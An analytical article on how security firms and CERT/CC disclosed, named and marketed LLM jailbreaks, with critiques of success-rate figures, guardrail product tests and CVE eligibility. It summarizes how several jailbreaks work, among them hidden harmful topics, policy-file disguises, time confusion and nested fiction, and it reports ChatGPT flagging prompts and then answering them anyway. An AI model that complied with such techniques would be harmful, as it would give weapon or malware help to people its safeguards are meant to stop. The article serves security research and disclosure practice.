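# How security vendors name, disclose and publicize LLM jailbreaks, and how AI labs respond

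## What happens when a security company discloses and names a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. In 2024 and 2025, several security companies published jailbreaks they had found and gave each a memorable name, as researchers had earlier done with serious software bugs. The security industry's established customs for reporting flaws developed around ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty code. Flaws in language models seldom have such a clear fix, and the companies differed considerably in how closely they followed those customs.

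The safeguards are called guardrails. Developers train some of them into the model, so that the model itself declines a request. They place others around the model, such as a content filter, which is a separate system that checks prompts and answers and blocks the harmful ones.

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product commonly practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces this process to two questions that the finder asks repeatedly: what to do with the information, and who else to tell. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. CERT/CC passes reports to makers and publishes advisories, which it calls "vulnerability notes". These public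 notices describe a vulnerability, list the affected makers and record what they have done. Many software flaws also receive an identifier in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. Some makers also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope.

### What the companies published, and whom they told

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two of the named jailbreaks. *Deceptive Delight* appeared in October 2024 and describes a method that hides a harmful topic among harmless ones. *Bad Likert Judge* followed around the turn of 2025. It is named after the Likert scale, the agree-to-disagree scale used in surveys, because the method has the model grade harmful text. Unit 42 coined both names and introduced them with phrases like "that we call".

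Unit 42 tested eight models for the first post and six for the second, and in both it replaced their names with numbers. It said it could not test every model and did not want to create a false impression of any provider. This is fair to the makers, since a ranking of eight models can easily look like a ranking of the whole market. But a business that runs "Model 3" can't tell that it does, and nobody outside Unit 42 can check later whether the maker of "Model 3" improved anything. Unit 42 was more open about the method. Both posts set out the conversation turn by turn, and *Bad Likert Judge* includes pictures of example prompts.

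Both posts end with a notice that Palo Alto Networks had shared the findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security firms that exchange information about threats so that each can protect its own customers. Neither post mentions telling the companies whose models Unit 42 had tested, though Unit 42 may have told them anyway. This practice of sharing with the Alliance suits malware better than jailbreaks. Once a security firm knows what a malicious file looks like, it can block the file for all its customers. The firm can adjust a filter to block a jailbreak, but if the weakness lies in the model, only someone with access to the model can retrain it.

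HiddenLayer, an AI security company, made nearly the opposite choices when it published Policy Puppetry on 24 April 2025. The name refers to disguising a request as a policy file. HiddenLayer's research post listed 21 models from eight makers and printed working prompts that readers could copy. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* listed the makers as Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen. HiddenLayer called the technique universal, which usually means that a jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and stressed that it also worked across models.

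HiddenLayer's research post does not mention whether the company warned any of the eight labs. Neither does its follow-up five days later, *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), nor SecurityWeek's report. TechSpective (2025) quotes four people from HiddenLayer, including its chief executive and its director of adversarial research, and none of them mentions notifying the labs. That article has the same date as the research post, so a journalist probably heard about the finding before the public did, which makes it odder that none of these sources mentions telling the labs.

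HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy*, as it stood in July 2026, described a 60-day window before the company shares an advisory and called helping vendors fix vulnerabilities its "primary concern". The policy may have read differently in April 2025. If the same window applied then, it probably had not passed for every model on the list, because HiddenLayer described one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as "newly announced".

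HiddenLayer wrote in its follow-up that the weakness lay deep in the models' training data and that developers would find it extremely difficult to mitigate. Although HiddenLayer did not make the argument itself, this supports publishing at once, because if no fix is coming, a waiting period leaves users uninformed and protects nobody. The argument has some force for describing the weakness, but much less for printing the prompts. Given a few weeks, a model's maker could at least have updated its filters to catch those prompts before anybody could paste them.

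NeuralTrust, founded in Barcelona in 2024 to protect companies' language model systems, came closest of the three firms to following the usual practice. Its researcher Ahmad Alobaid told SecurityWeek (*New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease*) that he had "stumbled" on the technique while running routine tests and at first thought something was wrong. *Echo Chamber* (Alobaid, 2025), which the company posted on 23 June 2025, explains that the name refers to how the method feeds a model's earlier answers back to it until they reinforce one another. The post names five models, three from OpenAI and two from Google, and describes the method in stages with a few short prompt fragments, but omits the full conversations.

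The post also doesn't mention notifying the labs. A day later, the company's chief operating officer, Alejandro Domingo Salvador, said that NeuralTrust had notified both Google and OpenAI, according to *AI Security Turning Point*, an article on the technology site TechRepublic (Abdullahi, 2025). Coordinated disclosure depends on the order of events, but the article gives no date for the notice. His statement would be true even if NeuralTrust had only emailed the labs on the morning of publication, so it is unclear whether they had any time to act.

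### The route through CERT/CC

The jailbreaks that went through CERT/CC came from individuals, and the first reached it only after many other attempts to report it had failed. In November 2024, David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found that he could get ChatGPT past its guardrails by confusing it about what year it was, a jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit. The fullest account of what Kuszmar did next is an article by the news site BleepingComputer, which is still available as a Digitpatrox repost titled *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*.

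Kuszmar contacted OpenAI but could not reach anyone who would take the report. OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, an outside company that collects vulnerability reports for its clients, but he did not want to file there because he thought the information too sensitive to give to a third party. He then tried the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and other agencies, and none of them helped. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German report on the case, the authorities showed no interest. Kuszmar told BleepingComputer that for weeks it felt like "being crushed to death". In December BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on his behalf and got no answer. Its journalists then pointed him to VINCE, the online platform through which CERT/CC takes reports, and CERT/CC was able to reach OpenAI. CISA supports CERT/CC, whose notes carry the line "Sponsored by CISA".

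CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January 2025. Between those dates, its staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. In their tests, ChatGPT deleted the prompt, labeled it a violation of the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. The note describes the method in a few paragraphs, without sample prompts, and credits Kuszmar. It also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked CERT/CC for the disclosure and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust.

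CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, but BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still working on the morning the note came out, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. ChatGPT still removed the prompts but responded to them anyway. OpenAI told BleepingComputer that it was continuing to add improvements but could not commit to a date for a full fix.

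Kuszmar later reported another jailbreak to CERT/CC. He called it Inception, and it works by nesting one fictional scene inside another. A second researcher, Jacob Liddle, reported a different jailbreak, but CERT/CC printed no name for it. Both jailbreaks worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording, and CERT/CC put them into a single note, VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). CERT/CC's notes record when it contacted each maker, which none of the company posts do.

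| Note | Maker | Notice | Publication | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit | OpenAI | 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 |
| VU#667211 | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 |
| VU#667211 | Meta | 18 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 38 |
| VU#667211 | X | 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 17 |
| VU#667211 | Microsoft | no date listed | 25 April 2025 | unknown |

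CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publication 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. In its guidance for makers, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them and allows some negotiation. Time Bandit was published exactly 45 days after the maker was notified. The first five makers in the later note had 50 days, five more than the standard period. The policy permits this, since CERT/CC may publish earlier or later when a threat is especially serious or trivial, when attackers are already exploiting it, or when a fix requires changing an established standard.

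CERT/CC notified Meta and X late, giving X only 17 days before publication. This did not break its policy, which commits CERT/CC to a good-faith effort to inform makers before it publishes but does not promise each of them the full 45 days. CERT/CC gave no reason for the late notices. It may have learned only during its tests that those services were affected, or it may have had trouble finding the right person to contact. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot assistant as vulnerable to both jailbreaks, yet Microsoft is missing from the list of makers that CERT/CC contacted.

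In its note, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it did not specify which companies changed what. The only reply it printed came from DeepSeek, which disputed that the problem was an architectural vulnerability.

In its policy, CERT/CC defends the 45-day deadline by saying that large organisations already find it tough and that a shorter one would not speed up repairs. It also argues that without a responsible way to publish, finders often feel they have no choice but to go public to force the maker to act. Kuszmar's weeks of unanswered messages show how a finder can reach that point. A security company with a blog and press contacts can publish whenever it likes and has less need of an intermediary to get a lab's attention.

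### What a name does

Security researchers were naming bugs long before LLM jailbreaks existed. The best-known example is Heartbleed, which the CVE catalogue lists as CVE-2014-0160. SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities* pointed out in 2020 that most people in the field would recognise the number as a vulnerability identifier, but few could say which vulnerability it refers to. Names are easier to remember, but they also carry emotional associations, which bothered Leigh Metcalf, a researcher at CERT/CC. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* quotes Metcalf: "Not every named vulnerability is a severe vulnerability". Metcalf added that discoverers often use sensational names to make their own work more visible.

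CERT/CC responded with Vulnonym, an experimental Twitter bot that gave each new CVE number a neutral name made of an adjective and a noun from Wiktionary. The bot used the Cantor depairing function, which turns each natural number into a unique pair of natural numbers. One number in the pair selected the adjective and the other selected the noun, so no two flaws shared a name. CVE-2020-16006 became Privileged Ukulele, and a high-risk flaw in Chrome for Android became Brisk Squirt, a name that isn't alarming but gives little information about the flaw.

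CERT/CC staff said they fully expected researchers to keep naming vulnerabilities and did not intend Vulnonym to replace those names, according to remarks reproduced in Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020). Red Hat, the software company, looked back at Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws with famous names, and concluded that the names had helped people talk about the problem but had not got it fixed more effectively than a CVE number alone would have.

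Just over four years after Vulnonym, CERT/CC put the name "Time Bandit" in the title of its own note. It mentioned "Inception" only in the body of VU#667211, in quotation marks, as the reporter's choice of name. A notice is harder to find without the name everybody else is using, which may explain this apparent retreat from CERT/CC's position in 2020. Vulnonym could not have supplied an alternative, because it worked from CVE numbers and CERT/CC's machine-readable record of Time Bandit lists only its own number, VU#733789. CERT/CC could still have used a plain title, as the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers and publishes advisories on them, did in December 2023. It announced a way around ChatGPT's restrictions as *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), which is accurate but hard to remember.

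VU#667211 covers two jailbreaks, one named and one unnamed, published on the same day by the same body. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on the note, it introduced Kuszmar's technique as "codenamed Inception", but it had to identify Liddle's with a sentence about how the prompt works, as any later writer must. This is only one pair of cases, but it shows that a finding that takes a full sentence to identify is awkward to cite and nearly impossible to search for.

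Later work soon referred to the jailbreaks by the names the companies had given them. Within months, Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge* cited "the recently discovered Deceptive Delight attack" alongside Crescendo, an earlier jailbreak from Microsoft. Echo Chamber, first described in a blog post, became the subject of a research paper in January 2026, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026). HiddenLayer, however, was inconsistent with its own name. It introduced its technique as Policy Puppetry, but five days later, in the follow-up of 29 April 2025, Sestito called it "Prompt Puppetry" throughout.

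Naming a jailbreak also leads people to associate it with a particular finder, and that credit can be wrong or incomplete. TechRepublic's June 2025 article presented Echo Chamber as NeuralTrust's discovery. In January 2026, after the name had been associated with NeuralTrust for half a year, the editors added a note crediting MindGardenAI, and the article now credits Nick Gamb of that firm with originally reporting it. The editors did not explain how Gamb's work relates to Alobaid's.

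The names worked very well as advertising. HiddenLayer reproduced the coverage by Forbes (2025) in its own newsroom, with "Policy Puppetry" in the third paragraph. In an announcement dated 26 June 2025, three days after Alobaid's post, NeuralTrust (2025) said that Echo Chamber had become "a global reference" and that articles about it had reached over 21 million readers a month. That figure looks like the combined monthly readership of the outlets involved, which would be far larger than the number of people who read about the jailbreak. NeuralTrust also told customers in the announcement that it had already built the attack into two of its products.

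## How far do the published numbers support the publicity and the products?

Most of the publicity relied on the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge is usually another language model, because people would otherwise have to read thousands of answers. Two companies can report the same rate and mean different things by it, depending on what they asked the model for, how many times they tried and how strict the judge was.

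### What a success rate measures

Unit 42 explained in some detail how it measured the success rate of Deceptive Delight. Its researchers wrote 40 unsafe topics by hand, prepared five versions of the jailbreak for each, and ran every version five times on each of eight models, for a total of 8,000 attempts. The jailbreak succeeded in 64.6% of attempts, compared with 5.8% when the researchers put the unsafe topics to the models directly.

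A model scored each answer for harmfulness and for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed the answer was, and an attempt succeeded if it got at least three out of five on both. In an appendix, Unit 42 called estimates of this kind "inherently subjective" and sensitive to the definition of success. The success rates in its own chart drop sharply for every model when an answer needs five out of five. The 8,000 attempts cover only 40 topics. Attempts on violent topics usually succeeded much more often than those on sexual or hateful ones, so a different mix of topics would have produced a different average.

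Unit 42 switched off the content filters for this test. That is a sensible way to examine a model's training, but the rate would probably be lower than 64.6% for a chatbot with its filters on.

The choice of judge can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models. One method, which translates requests into less common languages, was scored as successful 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers looked through one model's 50 answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Unit 42's quality score offers some protection against counting such answers as successes.

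Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a method with a 1% success rate per try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues liken careless comparisons of success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably, which is closer to what a defender wants to know.

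### The filter figure in Bad Likert Judge

For Bad Likert Judge, Unit 42 ran 1,440 cases across six models. It reported average success rates of 81%, 72%, 73%, 74%, 32% and 77%, a mean of 68.2%. It then turned on the strongest filters the AI services offered and reported that success fell by an average of "89.2 percentage points".

This is impossible, because a rate that starts at 68.2% can fall by 68.2 points at most. Unit 42's charts give slightly different averages, but the highest for any model is 87.6%, which is still too low. The figure makes sense only as a relative reduction, meaning that the filters stopped 89.2% of the attempts that had previously succeeded:

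- Success rate left after filtering: 68.2% × (1 − 0.892) = about 7.4%
- Fall in percentage points: 68.2 − 7.4 = about 60.8

The charts probably differ from the text because they leave out one of the eight categories, attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Model 6 scored zero there, so averaging only the other seven categories raises its result from 77% to 88% (77 × 8 ÷ 7), close to the chart's 87.6%. If the other models' averages leave out the same category, the filters would have left a success rate of about 8% instead of 7%.

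Unit 42 also gave two figures for how much the jailbreak raised success over plain requests: "more than 60%" in the summary and "over 75 percentage points" in the results section. The rise cannot have been over 75 points, because the success rate with the jailbreak averaged only 68.2%. The rise calculated from the charts and category results is a little over 60 points.

Unit 42 checked its judge against answers that people had scored. About 15 of every 100 answers that the judge counted as jailbreaks were not, and it missed about 17 of every 100 real ones, so the errors roughly cancel out in the total. The main findings hold despite the bad arithmetic. The jailbreak worked often on five of the six models, and filters stopped most of it. But Unit 42 repeated the figure of 89.2 points in its conclusion as evidence for using filters, and a reader who took it literally would expect filters to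 work better than they did.

### Echo Chamber's changing success rate

NeuralTrust's claims for Echo Chamber varied more. In *Echo Chamber*, its original post of 23 June 2025, the company reported success rates of over 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and over 40% for profanity and illegal activity. Three days later, it announced a rate "above 90%" in categories "such as violence, hate speech, and illegal instructions", which moved illegal activity from the lowest group to the highest. Further down the same announcement, it gave "over 40%" as the figure for all its categories.

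The press treated these numbers with varying care. SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* reported each group's result separately, including the 40% for illegal activity. SC Media also asked NeuralTrust whether the method could produce phishing messages or malware, and got no reply. SecurityWeek opened its report by saying that many leading models could be tricked into providing "almost anything".

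NeuralTrust's description of the test is inconsistent and incomplete. In the original post, the company reported 200 attempts per model, but eight categories with two starting prompts each and ten attempts per prompt make 160. It also described the targets as "two leading LLMs" after naming five, and it did not explain who or what judged the answers. With 20 attempts per category on each model, one success changes a model's rate in that category by five percentage points.

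The January 2026 research paper is much more informative. Alobaid and colleagues automated Echo Chamber and tested it on seven models with 12 tasks covering violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation. It succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Microsoft's Crescendo and 9.5% for DAN, an old single-prompt jailbreak. Crescendo did better on fraud, succeeding 66.7% of the time against Echo Chamber's 50.0%. Echo Chamber also succeeded 50.0% of the time on hacking, which partly answers SC Media's question.

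The two tests used different tasks and had only one model in common, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the lower figure doesn't show that the labs halved the problem in six months. In the later test, Echo Chamber succeeded against that model 72.7% of the time. Results also depend on who runs the jailbreak. When the researchers worked by hand on three tasks and five chatbots, with up to four attempts at each, they succeeded in 14 of 15 cases (93%). A company could honestly advertise a success rate of 93% or 45% for the same method, depending on which test it cited.

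The comparison with Crescendo is more reliable than the 45.0% figure because both methods used the same tasks and the same judge. The test was still small, with twelve tasks and seven models making 84 pairs, so Echo Chamber's lead is about a dozen successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was also one of the seven targets. The researchers added a second round of judging to catch false successes and checked the best-performing prompts by hand.

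### GPT-5 and the Molotov cocktail

On 8 August 2025, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5, NeuralTrust published Jordà (2025), *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*. The company had combined Echo Chamber with a fictional story to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail from GPT-5. Jordà called the results "qualitative" and reported one success on one objective, which proves that the jailbreak can work but doesn't show how often it does.

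The coverage sounded more conclusive. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reported that GPT-5 "fell in 24 hours" and quoted NeuralTrust on its "controlled trials". The phrase "nearly unusable" came from SPLX, another company that tests AI systems. The headline omits that SPLX was describing the "raw model", before a business adds its own instructions. SPLX also found gaps when it used OpenAI's instructions.

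Tenable, a third security company, also announced that it had jailbroken GPT-5 within 24 hours, again by asking for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Using the same request makes the demonstrations easy to understand, but they are weak evidence about more serious dangers because the weapon is crude and widely known. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) included comments from executives at two more security companies, SlashNext and Acuvity, but none from OpenAI.

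The episode was then added to the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak*, is labelled "AI Incident" and lists physical injury among the types of harm, but describes no injury. The reason given for the label is that the instructions could cause harm "if acted upon", so producing them already counts as harm. The summary and this reasoning are marked as AI-generated, with a notice that they should not be reported as the OECD's official views. A count of incidents in the monitor would still include this one, in which a security company tested a chatbot and redacted the answer.

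### What the companies sold

HiddenLayer published no success rate for Policy Puppetry in its follow-up post. Sestito warned there that "anyone with a keyboard" could now ask how to enrich uranium, and called external monitoring such as HiddenLayer's own AISec Platform "critical". The post ends by inviting readers to request a demo, but it includes no test of whether the platform stops the jailbreak.

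The press largely repeated HiddenLayer's message. SecurityWeek reported the company's claim that the technique could break the guardrails of all major models. Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) mentioned that some newer models required "minor adjustments" to the prompt, which is in tension with the "One Prompt" in its title. The article also named two HiddenLayer products, AISec and AIDR, as examples of the monitoring it said companies needed.

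NeuralTrust promoted its products in the same announcement in which it claimed 21 million monthly readers. It had added Echo Chamber to TrustGate, a gateway that screens traffic to and from a model, and TrustTest, a tool for testing a company's own systems. NeuralTrust said customers could now "simulate, detect, and neutralize" such jailbreaks, but it did not report how many TrustGate catches. Jordà's post on GPT-5 also ends by recommending "a proper red teaming and AI gateway". The research paper recommends filtering through a gateway too, but it concedes that complete coverage is hard to achieve and that attackers could get past filters with altered spellings.

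Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, was the most restrained. *Bad Likert Judge* has a "Related Products" heading, and both Unit 42 posts invite worried readers to contact the company's incident response team. But in both posts Unit 42 recommends content filters in general, and the ones it tested came with the AI services it was using. Its evidence therefore supports using filters that many customers already have, and doesn't show that they need another product from Palo Alto Networks.

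There is a reasonable case for what these companies did. A business that builds a customer service chatbot on somebody else's model can't retrain that model. It can add a filter, test its own system or decide not to use the model for a sensitive task, but only if it knows about the weakness. Unit 42's before-and-after comparison, once corrected, is good evidence that filters can stop most attempts with a known jailbreak. However, the comparison used the strongest settings and did not report how many harmless requests the filters blocked, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored even better.

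### What independent tests found

Buyers can't rely much on rankings that vendors produce. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. The researchers work at Beijing Caizhi Tech, which describes the other three as competitors, and DKnownAI Guard came first. It caught 96.5% of the threats and let through 90.4% of the harmless inputs, blocking the other 9.6%.

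The French research centre CeSIA ran an early independent test of five guardrail products, including Lakera Guard and Nvidia's NeMo (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*). Asking a general model such as GPT-4 whether a request was harmful gave better overall results than any of the five. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard recognised some elaborate jailbreaks but missed nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. Such requests are a slightly unfair test of a product designed to spot jailbreaks, but a customer who bought one as general protection would have had little defence against them.

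*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor test with a fairer design, covered 33 systems from 17 developers. It tested most specialised products only on the task they were made for, and measured false alarms as well as detection. The table gives some of the results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are general models that the researchers asked to act as filters. Prompt injection means slipping unauthorised instructions into the text that a model reads.

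| Task | System | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The specialised products had clearly improved at catching plainly harmful requests, matching the best general models and typically running about five times faster. They did much worse on jailbreaks, where every dedicated detector wrongly flagged more than 25% of harmless questions written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of them, but it would not block that share of normal traffic, because ordinary customers rarely write that way. Lakera could also argue that a bank's chatbot loses little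 by refusing anybody who does. Still, the result suggests that the product reacts mainly to the form of a prompt and much less to what the person wants.

A protected system may perform well even if the guardrail product contributes little. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the requests that a guardrail blocked from those that the model behind it refused. When the guardrail read disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it produced 41–45% of the refusals. Its share rose to 99% when the testers let it read the original, undisguised requests, which no real guardrail could do. Its share fell to 0% when the requests arrived as images, because the guardrail could read only text.

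The same study supports products that cover the right kind of input. One model answered 60% of harmful requests sent as images, and a guardrail that could read images cut this to 2%. Two text-only guardrails made no real difference. Unit 42's filter test compared the same models with and without filters, so differences in the results can be attributed to the filters.

Neither CeSIA test included jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, as Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Echo Chamber do. The tests therefore don't show whether guardrail products stop the jailbreaks that helped to advertise them. In March 2026 the testing company SecureIQLab published *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology*, a plan for evaluating AI security products. The plan is designed to comply with a testing standard from the antivirus industry, where buyers have long had outside tests to consult.

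## Is a jailbreak a vulnerability that deserves an advisory, a CVE or a severity score?

Companies can look up known flaws in ordinary software in the CVE catalogue, but neither of CERT/CC's two notes on jailbreaks shows a CVE identifier. In January 2025, CERT/CC called Time Bandit a "vulnerability" throughout its note, but three months later, in VU#667211, it wrote of "jailbreaks" and a "systemic weakness".

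Whether a jailbreak is called a vulnerability has practical consequences, but each consequence can be judged separately. A jailbreak could deserve an advisory but not a CVE identifier. It could also deserve only a severity score, which helps a maker decide what to fix first.

### The arguments on each side

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak fits the second part if a ban on weapon instructions counts as a security policy. It fits the first part badly, because a person who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail has not read or altered anyone's data or taken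 the service offline.

Those who call a jailbreak a vulnerability can point out that a safeguard has failed in a way others can repeat. The model's maker can usually do something about it, even if it can't retrain the model quickly, and other makers may have the same problem. CERT/CC relied on this last point in VU#667211, where it described two jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but wrote that their systemic nature heightened the risk. One worked on eight companies' services and the other on seven, so telling only one maker would have left most users exposed.

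A shared identifier would also prevent the kind of confusion HiddenLayer caused by using two names for one jailbreak. The security company Zafran argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of such identifiers for AI problems slows the whole process from discovery to fix.

The arguments against giving jailbreaks advisories, CVEs or severity scores mostly concern how language models work. The same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the failure can't be traced to a faulty line of code. A filter that catches one wording may miss another, so a fix may not last. The model's answer may also contain only information already available in a library.

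Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. In ordinary software, investigators trace an exploit back to the bug that made it possible, and the bug gets the identifier. With a jailbreak, the vulnerability would be whatever allows the jailbreak to work, and often nobody can say exactly what that is.

NVIDIA goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses. Before assigning one to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model had failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and whether the problem was specific to that model. It answers no to both in almost all cases, including jailbreaks. It compares a model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query, and places the fault with the application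 that let the query through. It makes one exception, for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and remove the specific poisoned file.

Saying that the fault lies in the application rather than the model is a good argument against giving a CVE to a file of model weights, but a weaker one against giving a CVE to a chatbot. OpenAI, for example, makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so it is responsible for the fault in either case.

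DeepSeek made a narrower objection in its reply to CERT/CC, dated 27 March 2025. It said the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example DeepSeek had received. No real information had leaked, so DeepSeek considered the case a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. The distinction is sensible, since leaking real hidden instructions would at least have breached confidentiality. But DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked. CERT/CC's note still lists the company as "Not Affected" by Inception, while its main text includes DeepSeek among the affected services, so the status line is misleading on its own.

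### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program lets approved organisations assign identifiers, and many of these organisations are companies that assign them to flaws in their own products. Under the programme's rules, a way around "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Guardrails are imperfect detection of this kind, so the rule probably excludes most jailbreaks.

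In 2019, Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but the flaw got no CVE, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). CERT/CC's two later notes on jailbreaks also have no CVEs.

Other programme rules favour assigning an identifier. An organisation may not refuse one solely because the product uses AI, and if it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning one. It should also assign one whether or not a fix exists, which weakens NVIDIA's point about fixability.

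A product's maker usually decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier. OpenAI assigns identifiers for its own products, and its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, though it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in the same sentence (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers, including those that run ChatGPT. Its refusal may not be final. If a vulnerability has been publicly disclosed and the maker won't assign an identifier, a supervising organisation must decide whether it qualifies. HiddenLayer has also joined the CVE programme as a numbering authority, but it would still have to give the affected maker the first opportunity to assign an identifier.

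Even if a maker were willing to give a jailbreak a CVE identifier, one might not be enough. CVE rules call for separate identifiers when products have the same problem but don't share the vulnerable code. Inception could therefore have needed eight, one for each service, losing the advantage of a single label.

In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which governs the CVE programme, heard that a working group was drafting a position on AI. By October the group had a draft playbook, and it told the Board that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The programme's rules that took effect in August 2026 have no separate section on AI.

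The CVE programme already accepts some AI flaws, including prompt injections. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a CVE record for a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. The record lists the affected versions and classifies the flaw under a category specific to language model prompts. An administrator can see from it that the fix is to install version 17.6.5 or 17.7.4. EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data, also received an identifier, CVE-2025-32711. In such cases the attacker gets at something that belongs to someone else, whereas the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is normally its user and gets an answer that the maker wanted to withhold.

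Companies draw the line in about the same place. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and counted which AI flaws they accepted. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws at all, so the counts are small.

| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
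| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |

Google rejected jailbreaks because they affect only "a user's own session" and because fully preventing them may be infeasible. The first reason is fair if the concern is one customer attacking another, but jailbreaks can also harm people outside the session, such as someone who receives a phishing email written by a jailbroken chatbot.

### Reporting a flaw instead

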